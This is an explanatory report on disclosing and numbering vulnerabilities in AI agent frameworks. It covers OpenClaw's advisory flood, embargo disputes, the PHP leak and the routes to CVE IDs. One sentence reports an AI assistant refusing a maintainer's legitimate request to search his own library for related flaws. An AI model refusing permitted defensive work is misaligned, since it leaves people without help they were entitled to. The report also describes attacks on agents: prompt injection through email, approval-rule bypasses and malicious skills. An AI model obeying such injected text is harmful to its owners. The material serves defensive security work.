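OpenClaw's exclusions also help the maintainers cope with the number of reports. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, the project accumulated 1,309 security advisories on GitHub, or about twelve a day. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They closed 95 of the 109 marked critical. Some of these reports argued that the agent had a remote code execution flaw because it runs commands, which is its purpose. The maintainers judged all the reports against their own trust model, so the totals cannot show whether that model is right.

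A later audit by the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). This result fits Steinberger's view that most "critical" reports were wrong, though the audit came after months of security work.

Paying for reports can attract bad ones. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 because of a flood of low-quality AI-generated reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But OpenClaw had the same problem even though it has no bounty. Steinberger thinks people want the credit, and calls every CVE against the project "a career trophy".

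Since the spring of 2026, more of the reports have been correct, but maintainers still cannot keep up. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation links the change to stronger AI models, starting with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used to receive about nine reports and enquiries a month, but by August it was receiving about 70. In May, Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws.

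Participants in the CVE Program's forum reported similar pressure, and some were receiving ten times as many reports as before. Several said obvious junk was disappearing, but a report could now look professional and still be wrong. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine described reports that cited files and functions that did not exist. Ayala's team is developing a tool called MINT to check for these false references before a maintainer spends time on the report. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA suggested that a project's security file can also reduce false positives by giving AI tools the context they lack.

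In the forum's survey, open-source maintainers tended to say that automation had barely reduced their manual work, while researchers were more positive. The organisers treated the survey as a trial, and overloaded people may have been more likely to attend, so the results are better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are. Jerry Gamblin argued at the forum that the growth in CVE records is not a catastrophe, because only a small share need urgent action. That may reassure an administrator choosing what to patch, but a maintainer has to examine a report before knowing whether it is urgent.

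Published advisories for Python packages show that many of the flaws in AI tools are real and serious. Costa counted 1,352 PyPI advisories from January to June 2026 in *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*. The share affecting AI tools rose from 16% in January to 34% in June. Of the 347 AI advisories, 71% were rated high or critical, compared with 45% of the others. The AI advisories often concerned missing or broken permission checks, the kind of boundary failure that a trust model like OpenClaw's accepts.

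One agent framework, PraisonAI, accounted for 120 of the advisories, including 38 published on a single day, and had fixed all 120 flaws. Without PraisonAI, the monthly number of advisories for AI tools still rose from 16 to 47. Costa's employer, Safety, sells a vulnerability database and benefits from alarming figures, but Costa also checked 261 of the AI advisories and found that 96% listed a fixed version. The counts partly reflect how closely people are looking for flaws. They also leave out reports that maintainers rejected, so they understate the maintainers' work. One in five AI advisories had no CVE ID, twice the rate for other packages.

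Participants in the CVE Program's forum said that organisations often cannot keep up with fixing the real flaws that AI tools find, and that some were missing repair deadlines. Akrites received thousands of reports in its first two months, and Robinson, who is also its chief technology officer, estimated that 30% were duplicates, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner has started sending some bug reports straight from the model, without human review, to open-source projects that opt in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers who opt in may learn of a flaw sooner, but they have to check for themselves whether it is real.

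## Setting a publication date and what to do when nobody answers

Once a maintainer accepts a report, they and the finder have to decide when to make the vulnerability public. They settle this in conversation because GitHub's private advisories have no field for an embargo or publication date, according to *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (PHP Foundation, 2026). Neither side can enforce the agreement, since the finder cannot make a volunteer write a fix and the maintainer usually cannot stop the finder from publishing.

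It helps if the finder proposes a date in the first message and says what would change it, such as signs that attackers are already using the flaw. The maintainer can reply in two sentences, confirming receipt and saying when they expect to assess the report. The PHP Foundation advises maintainers to promise only what they can deliver. Projects can state their usual embargo in their security policy, as the July guidance from CISA and its partners suggests. That guidance also advises against blanket non-disclosure agreements, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. A finder who signed one could not warn users if the project did nothing.

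### The customary periods

The best-known disclosure deadlines are 45 and 90 days. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the common standard after 2014. Both were responding to suppliers that left reported flaws unfixed for months or years. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for their users, allow at most 14 days on the private list where they share flaws. A fix usually exists by the time a flaw reaches the list, so they only need time to package it.

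Large open-source projects have adopted these limits. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) describes a 90-day maximum at the projects whose reports he coordinates and says their processes are "bursting at the seams".

A long embargo suits a company that can write and test a fix privately and then send it to every customer at once. In an open-source project, anyone can read the fix as soon as the maintainer commits it to the public repository, which may be days before users can install a new version. GitHub offers a temporary private copy of the repository for preparing the fix, but the project's automated tests do not run there, so the maintainer has to run them by hand.

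Linux developers have long relied on nobody noticing that a public patch fixes a security flaw. In the spring of 2026, Hyunwoo Kim found that the fixes for a Linux flaw called Copy Fail were insufficient. Kim posted a better patch in public and explained its security importance only to a closed list of engineers. Someone else noticed the change, worked out what it meant and said so publicly, which ended the embargo, according to *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026).

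Small projects also receive too many reports to give each one its own timetable. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, wrote in a comment reproduced in Willison (2026) that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. Anthropic runs a programme for finding flaws with its Mythos model. Six weeks in, the company and its partners had more than 1,500 confirmed high-severity or critical flaws in open-source projects, and maintainers had patched almost 100, according to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*.

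### The cohttp fix

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, argues that embargoes no longer give maintainers more time. His example is cohttp, a web library he helps maintain for the programming language OCaml. In mid-August 2026 he received a private report of a path traversal flaw, which lets a visitor reach files outside the folder a website is meant to serve. The finder had used Anthropic's Claude Fable.

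Before examining the patch, Madhavapeddy asked his own AI agent to look for similar problems. Claude refused on security grounds, but the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and his agent produced a working attack on a local test server in under a minute. He then published the proposed fix for other developers to review. He writes in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) that within about ten minutes his website was receiving probes that matched the flaw. He released the fixed version on 22 August. Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff*, dates the public fix to 14 August, so attackers could read it for eight days before users could install the release.

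The timing is suggestive but not conclusive, because automated scanners constantly look for path traversal on websites. The case is better evidence against fixing flaws in public than against embargoes, since Madhavapeddy reports no probes while the flaw was private. His own experiment is more worrying, because if a rough description is enough for an agent to find a flaw, a careless question on a mailing list could end an embargo.

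Madhavapeddy also cites the mean time from a patch to the first attack, which was about 63 days in 2018–19 and is now minus seven, so attacks on average come before the patch. He also cites Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, which attackers exploited 20 hours after the advisory. The mean covers only exploited flaws, so it is weak evidence of how often an embargo fails. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that his remedy is to patch and release faster. That is easier for Google, which can update people's Chrome browsers directly, than for a library whose maintainers do not control the programs that use it.

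### Whether to treat AI-found flaws as already public

Maintainers on the oss-security mailing list had been debating the same problem since April. Stanley opened the discussion in a message archived by Openwall (2026), saying he was tempted to assume that any flaw found with a language model is "trivially discoverable by others" and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. He also worried that AI companies train on users' prompts and results, which might help a later user find the same flaw. He presented this as a presumption and asked how long the lag would be.

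Jacob Bachmeyer went further and said that maintainers should consider these flaws publicly known already. Tarreau (2026) replied that he was increasingly doing so. By May, Coopersmith (2026) cited Linux kernel and DNS server developers who seemed to agree. Bachmeyer (2026) later argued that the work of keeping a flaw secret can delay the patch, and that the delay is worthwhile only if it keeps attackers from learning of the flaw. But an attacker can run the same tool as the finder, so he suggested treating duplicate reports as a signal to drop the embargo and hurry.

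The many duplicate reports that Akrites receives are some evidence for this view, but they show only that several well-meaning people found the same flaw, and attackers may be looking elsewhere. Another participant, Greg (2026), objected that dropping an embargo does not help get a fix written. He said it interrupts maintainers more often and slows them down, so he would do it only in real emergencies.

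Red Hat also defends coordination. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argues that disclosure still needs a process run by people and based on trust, despite the speed of AI. Red Hat distributes other people's software and needs advance notice to prepare its own updates, so it would lose more if embargoes ended than a project with no distributors would.

An embargo gives maintainers time to write a fix and distributors time to package it. A small agent project often needs only time to write the fix, so its embargo should last about as long as the repair takes. Waiting ninety days would expose its users to the risk that someone else finds the flaw, for no benefit.

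### The PHP leak and OpenAI's plan

PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, needs both kinds of time. Barnes (2026) explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that PHP's developers publish source code, which Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and others turn into the versions people install.

A PHP developer saw the first signs of a serious memory flaw in 2024. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix because every option risked breaking something. Nobody yet knew how to exploit the flaw, and work stalled repeatedly. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported that the flaw let attackers run code on a server, and OpenAI reported the same root cause that day. A third company, Wiz, found it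 on 19 August. Calif and Wiz had both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the situation Bachmeyer had described.

The developers planned to release fixes on 22 October at 14:00 UTC. The embargo held for ten weeks, until the CVE IDs began circulating online on the afternoon of 20 October. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user later admitted to breaking the embargo by accident and said they had not known about it. The developers brought the release forward by a day. That evening Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies spread.

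Then Chainguard, a distributor with early access to the patch, published fixed software more than six hours before the new release time. Its chief executive said that reports of working attacks justified this. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports are not credible. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the foundation had checked several supposed attacks circulating on the Tuesday evening and found none that worked. Chainguard's early release protected its own customers but let attackers study the fix before everyone else received it.

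Attackers tried to exploit the flaws after the release, but Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of mass website hacks was "largely averted". The weeks of preparation probably helped, because they gave Cloudflare and similar companies time to write filters that protected websites before their owners updated them.

OpenAI published a plan for similar cases on the day of the release, in *Patch the Planet*. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

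1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use advanced AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as distributors, hosting companies and security firms, get early notice.
3. The group brings in governments. For PHP these included CISA and two White House bodies.
4. Once the fix and the plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
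5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and keeps helping people install the update.

Maintainers make the final decision on who hears about a flaw early, based on an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. The group reconsiders the date if attackers use the flaw, if it leaks, if a public patch reveals it or if slow repairs increase the danger. OpenAI has not decided how long the embargo should last or how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks, and is asking for advice on both.

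The plan assumes that a project has partners to call on. PHP had full-time developers, paid by the foundation, who worked through weekends on the fix. A lone maintainer could use the first and last stages but would gain little from notifying many people early, any of whom might leak the details.

### When nobody answers

A project that hasn't replied may still be working on the problem. Wiz reported its PHP findings on 24 August and, by its own timeline, got an acknowledgement on 21 September, although the developers had been working on the underlying flaw throughout. A finder should send a reminder before concluding that a project is abandoned. If the project is abandoned or its maintainer is hostile, the finder can try the following people in turn, though none of them can force a volunteer to write a fix.

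The first is another maintainer. The commit history and the package registry show who has recently merged changes or published releases. That person can release a fix if they still have the access rights. Before sending any details, the finder should ask whether that person is still involved.

The hosting platform comes next. GitHub can remove malicious code, but an accidental vulnerability doesn't break its rules, and GitHub won't fix a project for its owner. Some registries, including PyPI, can transfer an abandoned package to a new maintainer, though this is slow. Registries can also influence what users install. Composer, the standard installer for PHP packages, by default refuses to select versions that a published advisory lists as vulnerable. This protects users even if the maintainer never replies, but only once the flaw is public.

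CERT/CC accepts reports when a finder cannot reach a supplier. Unlike MITRE, it acts as a go-between, and it has coordinated a jailbreak that affected several companies' models. It can contact the maintainer, assign a CVE ID and publish a notice when its 45-day disclosure period ends, whether or not there is a fix. It can also decline a case. Some maintainers who ignore strangers will answer CERT/CC, though they are not obliged to.

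National response teams, such as Japan's JPCERT/CC and Spain's INCIBE, do similar work. They are most useful when the maintainer lives in their country or public services there run the software. Some governments can impose deadlines on commercial suppliers, but these rarely apply to unpaid volunteers.

A downstream distributor may be able to do more than any of these. Open-source licences let a company or Linux distribution that ships the framework patch its own copy, change an unsafe default or drop the package. These steps protect only the distributor's own users, and each additional recipient of the vulnerability details adds to the risk of a leak.

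Public disclosure is the last step, and the finder needs nobody's permission to take it. The finder should name the affected versions and explain how users can protect themselves, without including a working attack. Publishing may embarrass a maintainer into acting, but it also informs attackers. If attackers are already using the flaw, the finder should publish much sooner, because secrecy then mostly keeps users from protecting themselves.

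### A dated example

Suppose one person maintains Mailhand, an invented agent framework that answers its owner's email. A finder using a public AI model discovers that text in an incoming message can make the agent forward files without the promised approval.

On 11 January 2027, the finder reports the flaw through GitHub's private form and proposes publishing on 10 February. Thirty days should be enough for a small fix when no distributors need time to prepare, and waiting longer is risky because somebody else with the same model could find the flaw.

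**18 January.** Nobody has replied. The finder emails the address on the package's registry page and keeps the date.

**25 January.** The finder contacts a second person, who published a release last summer and can still publish packages. This person does not know the code, so the finder withholds the vulnerability details and asks them to phone the maintainer.

**1 February.** Nobody has answered yet, so the finder sends CERT/CC the report and copies of the earlier messages. CERT/CC takes the case, and its 45-day disclosure period will end on 18 March. The finder agrees to wait until then because nobody seems to be exploiting the flaw and users have no fix to install, but will publish sooner if either changes.

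**4 February.** The maintainer, who has been travelling, accepts the report and offers a release on 18 February. The finder and CERT/CC agree. The maintainer requests a CVE ID the same day because GitHub now takes weeks to assign one, and decides not to delay the release for it.

**12 February.** The fix is ready in the private copy, and the finder confirms that it works. The maintainer searches for the same mistake elsewhere and finds it in the calendar code. They decide to fix both in one release and keep the publication date.

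On 16 February, a stranger opens a public issue asking why approvals don't cover email attachments. This effectively ends the embargo, so the maintainer releases two days early. They merge the fix, publish the new version, check that users can download it and publish the advisory within the hour.

If the maintainer had never replied, the finder and CERT/CC would have published on 18 March without a fix and told users to disconnect Mailhand from their email or stop using it.

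## Getting an identifier: the OpenClaw advisories and the routes to a CVE

Publishing a GitHub advisory does not automatically produce a CVE ID. Maintainers can publish an advisory on their own, but to get an ID they must go through a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), supply more details and wait. Many projects request one later or not at all. In early 2026, OpenClaw published so many advisories without CVE IDs that a security company tried to claim IDs for them in bulk. The attempt started an argument about who should assign IDs to such flaws and whether the flaws need them.

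### The one-click flaw

One of OpenClaw's first CVE records describes a way to take over an agent by getting its owner to click a link. OpenClaw's web interface accepted a gateway address in a link, connected to it without asking, and sent it the owner's authentication token. An attacker could put their own server's address in the link, collect the token, and use it to run commands through the owner's gateway.

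The flaw is CVE-2026-25253. Jerry Gamblin's *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026) gives its severity as 8.8, and the score would be 9.8 if the attack did not require a click from the owner. As is usual, the fix came first, in OpenClaw version 2026.1.29 at the end of January, and the CVE record followed on 1 February with a reference to the GitHub advisory.

The project's name changes can make its CVE records harder to find. It began as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January after a trademark dispute, and was renamed OpenClaw on 29 January. The record for CVE-2026-25253 includes all three names, but its package address still points to "clawdbot". Another record from the same week, CVE-2026-24763, lists "clawdbot" as both supplier and product, so a tool that searches only for the product name "openclaw" could miss it.

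### VulnCheck's attempt to claim 170 advisories

*OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) reports that OpenClaw published more than 200 advisories within three weeks of going viral. VulnCheck, a security firm and CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), listed 170 that had no CVE ID. Its customers had been asking about them, and Caitlin Condon, its vice president of research, wanted the flaws to have CVE IDs "before they are weaponized".

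VulnCheck tried to claim all 170 at once through DIBS, an informal signal among CNAs. A CNA that calls "dibs" on a vulnerability tells the others that it intends to evaluate it and may assign an ID. This reduces the risk that two CNAs will assign IDs to the same flaw.

VulnCheck had already written to two OpenClaw maintainers. One did not reply, and the other answered, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." MITRE, as a Top-Level Root, then rejected the bulk claim. It said DIBS is for identifying a particular vulnerability that meets the program's criteria, and that CNAs cannot use it to mark a whole supplier as "hot". VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was probably the wrong format, and the request was closed.

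MITRE's concern about process was reasonable, because a CNA that reserves 170 flaws before examining them stops other CNAs from handling any of them, including any it never examines. But OpenClaw's maintainers had confirmed each flaw by publishing an advisory, and the CNA rules say that CNAs should agree when a supplier decides a vulnerability exists. The maintainers' preference for GitHub advisories did not prevent CVE assignment, because OpenClaw was not a CNA with a right of first refusal.

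MITRE refused the bulk claim, but CNAs could still assign CVE IDs to the flaws individually. Gooding counted 255 advisories on OpenClaw's security page on 10 March. The next day, Gamblin's tracker listed 81 CVE records, which suggests that about 174 of the advisories had no CVE ID. CNAs had published 46 of the 81 records on 5 March. VulnCheck probably assigned most of those 46, because their titles are in the format it uses.

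Published advisories had more than doubled to 535 by the end of April, and VulnCheck kept assigning IDs. One of its later records, CVE-2026-53833, covers OpenClaw's integration with the Chinese chat service QQ. Anyone allowed to message the agent could change a streaming setting that only administrators should control. GCVE's *CVE-2026-53833* (2026) dates the public disclosure to 28 May. VulnCheck reserved the ID on 10 June and published the record on 12 June, so users who rely on CVE learned of the flaw 15 days after its disclosure. VulnCheck had taken six days over the configuration flaw in May. In the 180 days before GCVE's assessment, it published 7,824 records for all products, or about 43 a day.

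### What the advisories described

In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) of Texas A&M University looked at what these advisories had in common. They started with 190 advisories in February and extended the set to 470 by 15 April. They compared the code before and after fixes, and classified each flaw by the part of OpenClaw where it occurred and the attack stage at which someone could use it.

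The researchers took five of the six stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods: initial access, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. They added "context manipulation", in which an attacker changes what the model believes without running any code or breaking any access control. Their counts by component were:

| Part of OpenClaw | February | 15 April |
|---|---|---|
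| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 |
| Chat channels | 35 | 119 |
| Rules for approving commands | 46 | 77 |
| Tools the agent can call | 40 | 69 |
| Container sandbox | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| Text the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Host system, model provider and messages between agents | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

Many of the flaws repeated a few design mistakes. OpenClaw connected to 15 messaging platforms, and the code for each one separately checked whether a sender was allowed to give instructions. Several of these checks relied on details that senders could change. In the Nextcloud Talk integration, for instance, an attacker could get into restricted conversations by setting their display name to match an approved user's ID.

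The approval rules for commands had a similar problem. OpenClaw tried to recognise dangerous commands from their text, but the same command can be written in many ways. For example, it blocked the `--compress-program` option of `sort` but allowed abbreviations that `sort` also accepts, such as `--compress-prog`, without asking for approval. That flaw, CVE-2026-28363, has a severity of 9.9, the highest in Gamblin's tracker. Blocking the abbreviation would not stop the other tricks the researchers describe, such as splitting a command across lines. Because each trick needs its own fix, each can have its own CVE ID, so one bad assumption can lead to many CVE records.

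Separate records can also understate the danger. Suwansathit and colleagues found that an attacker could combine the flaws in three advisories, each rated moderate or high, to run code on the host without logging in. Someone who ranked the three by their individual scores might postpone a patch needed to break the chain.

The study shows where people found flaws in OpenClaw's code, but it is a poor guide to how often prompt injection succeeds. Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the text the model reads, partly because OpenClaw's scope excludes prompt injections that do not also bypass another protection. The advisories also seem to cover mainly flaws the maintainers accepted, since people had submitted well over a thousand reports by the end of April. Some attacks cannot get a CVE ID. The researchers describe a malicious skill, an add-on containing instructions for the agent, that installed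 harmful software in two stages without involving the approval rules. Because the skill was malicious by design, it did not count as a vulnerability under the CNA rules.

### The supplier's own CNA

A finder or maintainer who wants a CVE ID should first check whether the supplier is on the CVE Program's list of partners. If it is, the supplier's own CNA gets the first chance to assign the ID, as Amazon's did for the Strands flaw. This route is usually best because the supplier knows which versions are affected and can publish the record alongside the fix.

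The CVE system had more than 530 CNAs by August 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026), but a small agent project is unlikely to be one. CNAs must meet deadlines and keep records, which a volunteer may not want to do. Large suppliers that are CNAs can refuse to assign CVE identifiers to some flaws, as OpenAI does with jailbreaks.

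Some CNAs stop responding. In August 2026 the CVE Board discussed a recently approved policy for inactive CNAs, which can lose their status. The program then takes back and rejects any IDs they reserved but never used, so a finder with an ID from an inactive CNA should check that the CNA has published a record.

Other CNAs respond but take shortcuts. One had been putting several vulnerabilities into a single record, citing rising volumes and efficiency. Members of the CVE Board objected that this disrupts scanners and other tools that need to identify each vulnerability separately. At its 2 September meeting, the Board planned to change "should" to "must" wherever the rules call for one vulnerability per ID. It also wants formal penalties for CNAs that break the rules, from a notice or retraining up to possible removal. These changes would keep the records usable, but a CNA facing a surge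 like OpenClaw's could not save time by combining vulnerabilities.

### GitHub

Most agent projects are on GitHub, which is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) and can assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities in the open-source projects it hosts. The maintainer requests an ID from the draft advisory, and GitHub checks the request and publishes the CVE record once the advisory is public. The request is free and uses a form the maintainer has already filled in.

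Only someone with control of the advisory can make the request, so a finder cannot do it alone. If the maintainer thinks a GHSA number is enough, as OpenClaw's did, no request is made. GitHub can also take weeks, which is why the maintainer in the Mailhand example asked early.

A finder can ask in the first report whether the maintainer intends to request a CVE ID. If not, the finder can ask whether the maintainer objects to another CNA assigning one. The maintainer cannot veto the assignment, but asking avoids duplicate requests for the same flaw.

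### A research CNA

Some CNAs assign CVE IDs to flaws in other organisations' products. According to the CVE Program's *Wiz Added as CVE Numbering Authority (CNA)* (2024), for example, the cloud security company Wiz covers its own products, as well as any vulnerabilities it discovers or is told about, unless they fall within another CNA's scope. VulnCheck assigned its OpenClaw IDs in a similar role.

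A finder can go through a research CNA when the maintainer is willing to fix the flaw but not to deal with the CVE system. The finder sends the CNA the advisory or other evidence, and the CNA writes the record. A research CNA can also move faster than GitHub because it doesn't have to wait for the maintainer to request a CVE.

But the CNA chooses its own cases. VulnCheck took an interest in OpenClaw because its clients were interested, and a little-known framework with the same flaw might get no attention. The CNA may also know the code less well than the supplier does. If it misidentifies the vulnerable versions, users of a safe version may get a false alarm, or users of a vulnerable one may get no warning.

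The CSAI Foundation, which works on AI security, plans a CNA for agent software, but it is unclear whether the CVE Program has admitted it. Such a CNA could develop a consistent approach to approval gates, sandboxes and trust models, which general-purpose CNAs now judge case by case. It would still have to leave flaws in a supplier's products to that supplier's own CNA, if there is one.

### The CNA of last resort, and abandoned projects

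If no other CNA's scope covers the product, the finder can apply to a CNA of last resort, usually MITRE. They should list the other CNAs they tried and include a reproducible demonstration, because there may be no supplier to confirm the flaw. They will also need a public reference, which may have to be their own write-up if the project is abandoned.

Responsibility can still be hard to assign. Suppose a popular agent framework includes a small library for reading PDFs, and the library's only author stopped answering messages two years ago. Others have since published modified copies. A finder discovers that a malicious PDF can make the library run commands. The framework's maintainers can remove the library from their own product, but they don't represent the original author or the people who publish the copies. A CNA has to decide whether the affected product is the framework, the original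 library or a modified copy before it can write a useful record.

At the CVE Program's July forum, Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools are finding more flaws in abandoned projects and in components that other software depends on, where it may be unclear who should assign the CVE ID. CNAs of last resort may have to coordinate among themselves, decide from incomplete technical information, and transfer the record later if a responsible owner turns up. They also depend on suppliers to check technical claims, but overloaded suppliers may not answer in time, and growing queues slow all of this work.

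A CNA that lowers its standards to clear the queue can end up assigning IDs to vulnerabilities that don't exist. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security firm JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that an AI had invented 54 of them. The fake CVEs still reached the US government's vulnerability database, and one had a severity of 10 out of 10. The rule that CNAs should err on the side of assigning an ID helps finders whose suppliers have disappeared, but it also makes it easier to get an ID for a convincing fake.

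### The pilot for AI companies

AI companies now find many flaws in other people's software, and CISA wants them to assign more of the CVE identifiers. At a conference in April 2026, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By August the program had announced a pilot that lets selected companies assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities they discover with their own models.

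The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* adds requirements to the ordinary CNA rules. A company that finds a flaw in a volunteer's agent framework would have to do roughly the following:

1. Reproduce the flaw and have a person validate it. The company must also identify the type of weakness, the affected versions, and where to find the code.
2. Consider whether the flaw matters in practice. If an attacker could reach it only in a setup that the project does not support, or one with no real security relevance, the company should not assign an ID.
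3. Check the CVE Program's list of partners. If the supplier is a CNA, or appears there under another CNA, the company must leave the assignment to that CNA.
4. Read the project's security policy. If the policy names a different CNA, the company has to work with it unless restrictive terms make that impossible.
5. Tell the maintainer about the flaw, and explain that they can get an ID from a CNA of their choice.
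6. Wait 72 hours. If the supplier is not a CNA and no other CNA has assigned an ID and published a record by then, the company can do both.

The company also has to check for duplicates, consult its Root if the scope is unclear, and suggest a fix where feasible, unless the maintainer has said not to send them. If it publicly discloses a vulnerability, it must provide a CVE ID and record, however minor the flaw, so that companies can't announce thousands of vulnerabilities and assign IDs only to the serious ones.

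The second step would probably rule out some reports about OpenClaw. The project does not support gateways that are open to the public internet, so a flaw that attackers can reach only through such a gateway should not get an ID under the pilot. For an abandoned project with no written policy, the company would have to decide what counts as a supported setup.

The 72-hour rule could cause trouble for volunteer maintainers. Under the general CNA rules, a similar limit applies when a flaw is already public and the responsible CNA has not acted. The pilot's version has no such condition. Read alone, it would let a company publish a record of an unfixed flaw while the maintainer was away for a long weekend. The pilot also instructs companies to follow a coordinated disclosure process and minimise "avoidable zero-day exposure", the time when people know about a flaw but have no fix. It does not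 specify which instruction takes priority. The safer reading is that the 72-hour rule determines who may assign the number, while the embargo still determines when the record becomes public.

The CVE Program encourages pilot participants to test products whose suppliers do not respond or have no CNA of their own. If companies do this, the pilot could help the projects that the existing routes serve worst. But the pilot covers only flaws that a company finds with its models, so an independent researcher who finds a flaw in an abandoned framework would still have to use one of the other routes.

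The pilot's rules do not name any participants. In April, Johannes Clos of ENISA described Anthropic as a potential CNA, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but this does not show that Anthropic has joined the pilot. The pilot will run for six months before a formal review, after which the CVE Program can continue, change, expand or end it.

Some CNAs were uneasy about the plan. The CVE Board discussed how the community saw the pilot's purpose and terminology, and reaffirmed that the pilot works within the existing rules. It also asked a small group to look at scope, duplicates and who gets credit for a discovery. These questions matter to human finders because an AI company that reports the same flaw a day later could still be the one that publishes the record.

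### Whether a flaw needs a CVE ID at all

MITRE's refusal of VulnCheck's claim led some security professionals to question relying on the CVE system. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who heads security research at CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, asked why anyone needed CVE IDs for flaws that already had public, documented GitHub advisories. He thinks people should stop relying on a single hierarchy and instead treat several sources as equally important. Leonardo Lanzi of GARR-CERT, the response team for Italy's research network, agreed that a single central archive is a single point of failure.

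Josh Bressers, vice president of security at the software security company Anchore, thought MITRE was being "overly pedantic" when someone had volunteered to do the work. He agreed that other identifiers may be the long-term answer, and said more mature security teams already use them. But many organisations still ignore anything without a CVE ID, which he called "an annoying reality".

Dulaunoy is right that a GHSA number can identify a flaw as precisely as a CVE ID. Relying on one central system is also a real risk. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its government funding for CVE was about to run out, and CISA extended the contract only hours later. But Bressers has the stronger argument about what to do now. Many company scanners, patching tools and compliance systems use CVE IDs, so an administrator may never see a flaw that has only a GHSA number. A maintainer who skips the CVE ID saves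 some work but makes people who rely on these tools less likely to install the fix.

GCVE, a decentralised numbering scheme that CIRCL started in 2025, puts Dulaunoy's idea into practice. Each participating organisation has its own number, and its IDs consist of "GCVE", that number, the year and a final number that the organisation chooses. Unlike a CNA, the organisation does not have to get its IDs from a central program or follow that program's rules on what to number. It could therefore give an ID to a jailbreak or an unsafe default that a CNA would reject.

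GCVE uses the organisation number 0 for CVE IDs to stay compatible with the older system. CVE-2026-53833, the QQ flaw, is therefore also GCVE-0-2026-53833. GCVE's page for it combines VulnCheck's record with information from NIST and CISA, and lets people add sightings, such as evidence that attackers are using the flaw.

This freedom also lets two organisations give the same flaw different IDs, which somebody then has to link. Organisations may apply very different standards, so users have to decide which ones to trust. A GCVE ID is also little help to an administrator whose scanner reads only CVE IDs.

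The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wants to spread control within the CVE system. It became a Root in November 2025 and hopes to become a Top-Level Root, on the same level as CISA and MITRE. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA told Nextgov/FCW that organisations in Europe, Japan and perhaps other regions could oversee the CNAs near them. This would make the system less dependent on the United States while keeping one ID per flaw, but it would not give a reluctant maintainer any more reason to request a CVE ID.

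## Checking the record and getting the warning to users

An advisory protects users only after they learn of it and install the fix. Most administrators rely on a scanner or an alert service rather than reading advisories directly. A flaw with a CVE ID, a fix and a public advisory can still produce no alert because one field is missing from the data these tools use.

### From the advisory to the alert

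Suppose the maintainer of Mailhand, the invented email agent, has published a GitHub advisory and obtained a CVE ID. The warning now travels by two routes.

The first route runs through GitHub. The advisory appears immediately on the project's page. GitHub's curators then match it to a package in a registry such as npm, check the affected versions and add it to the GitHub Advisory Database as a reviewed advisory. This triggers alerts from Dependabot, GitHub's service that warns projects about vulnerable components. OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities that Google started in 2021, also imports the reviewed advisory. An OSV record gives the registry, the package name and the versions that introduced and fixed the flaw, so a tool can match it to installed packages without data from the NVD. For example, OSV's *GHSA-hmgh-466j-fx4c* (2025) includes the date of GitHub's review, but its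 field for an NVD publication date is empty.

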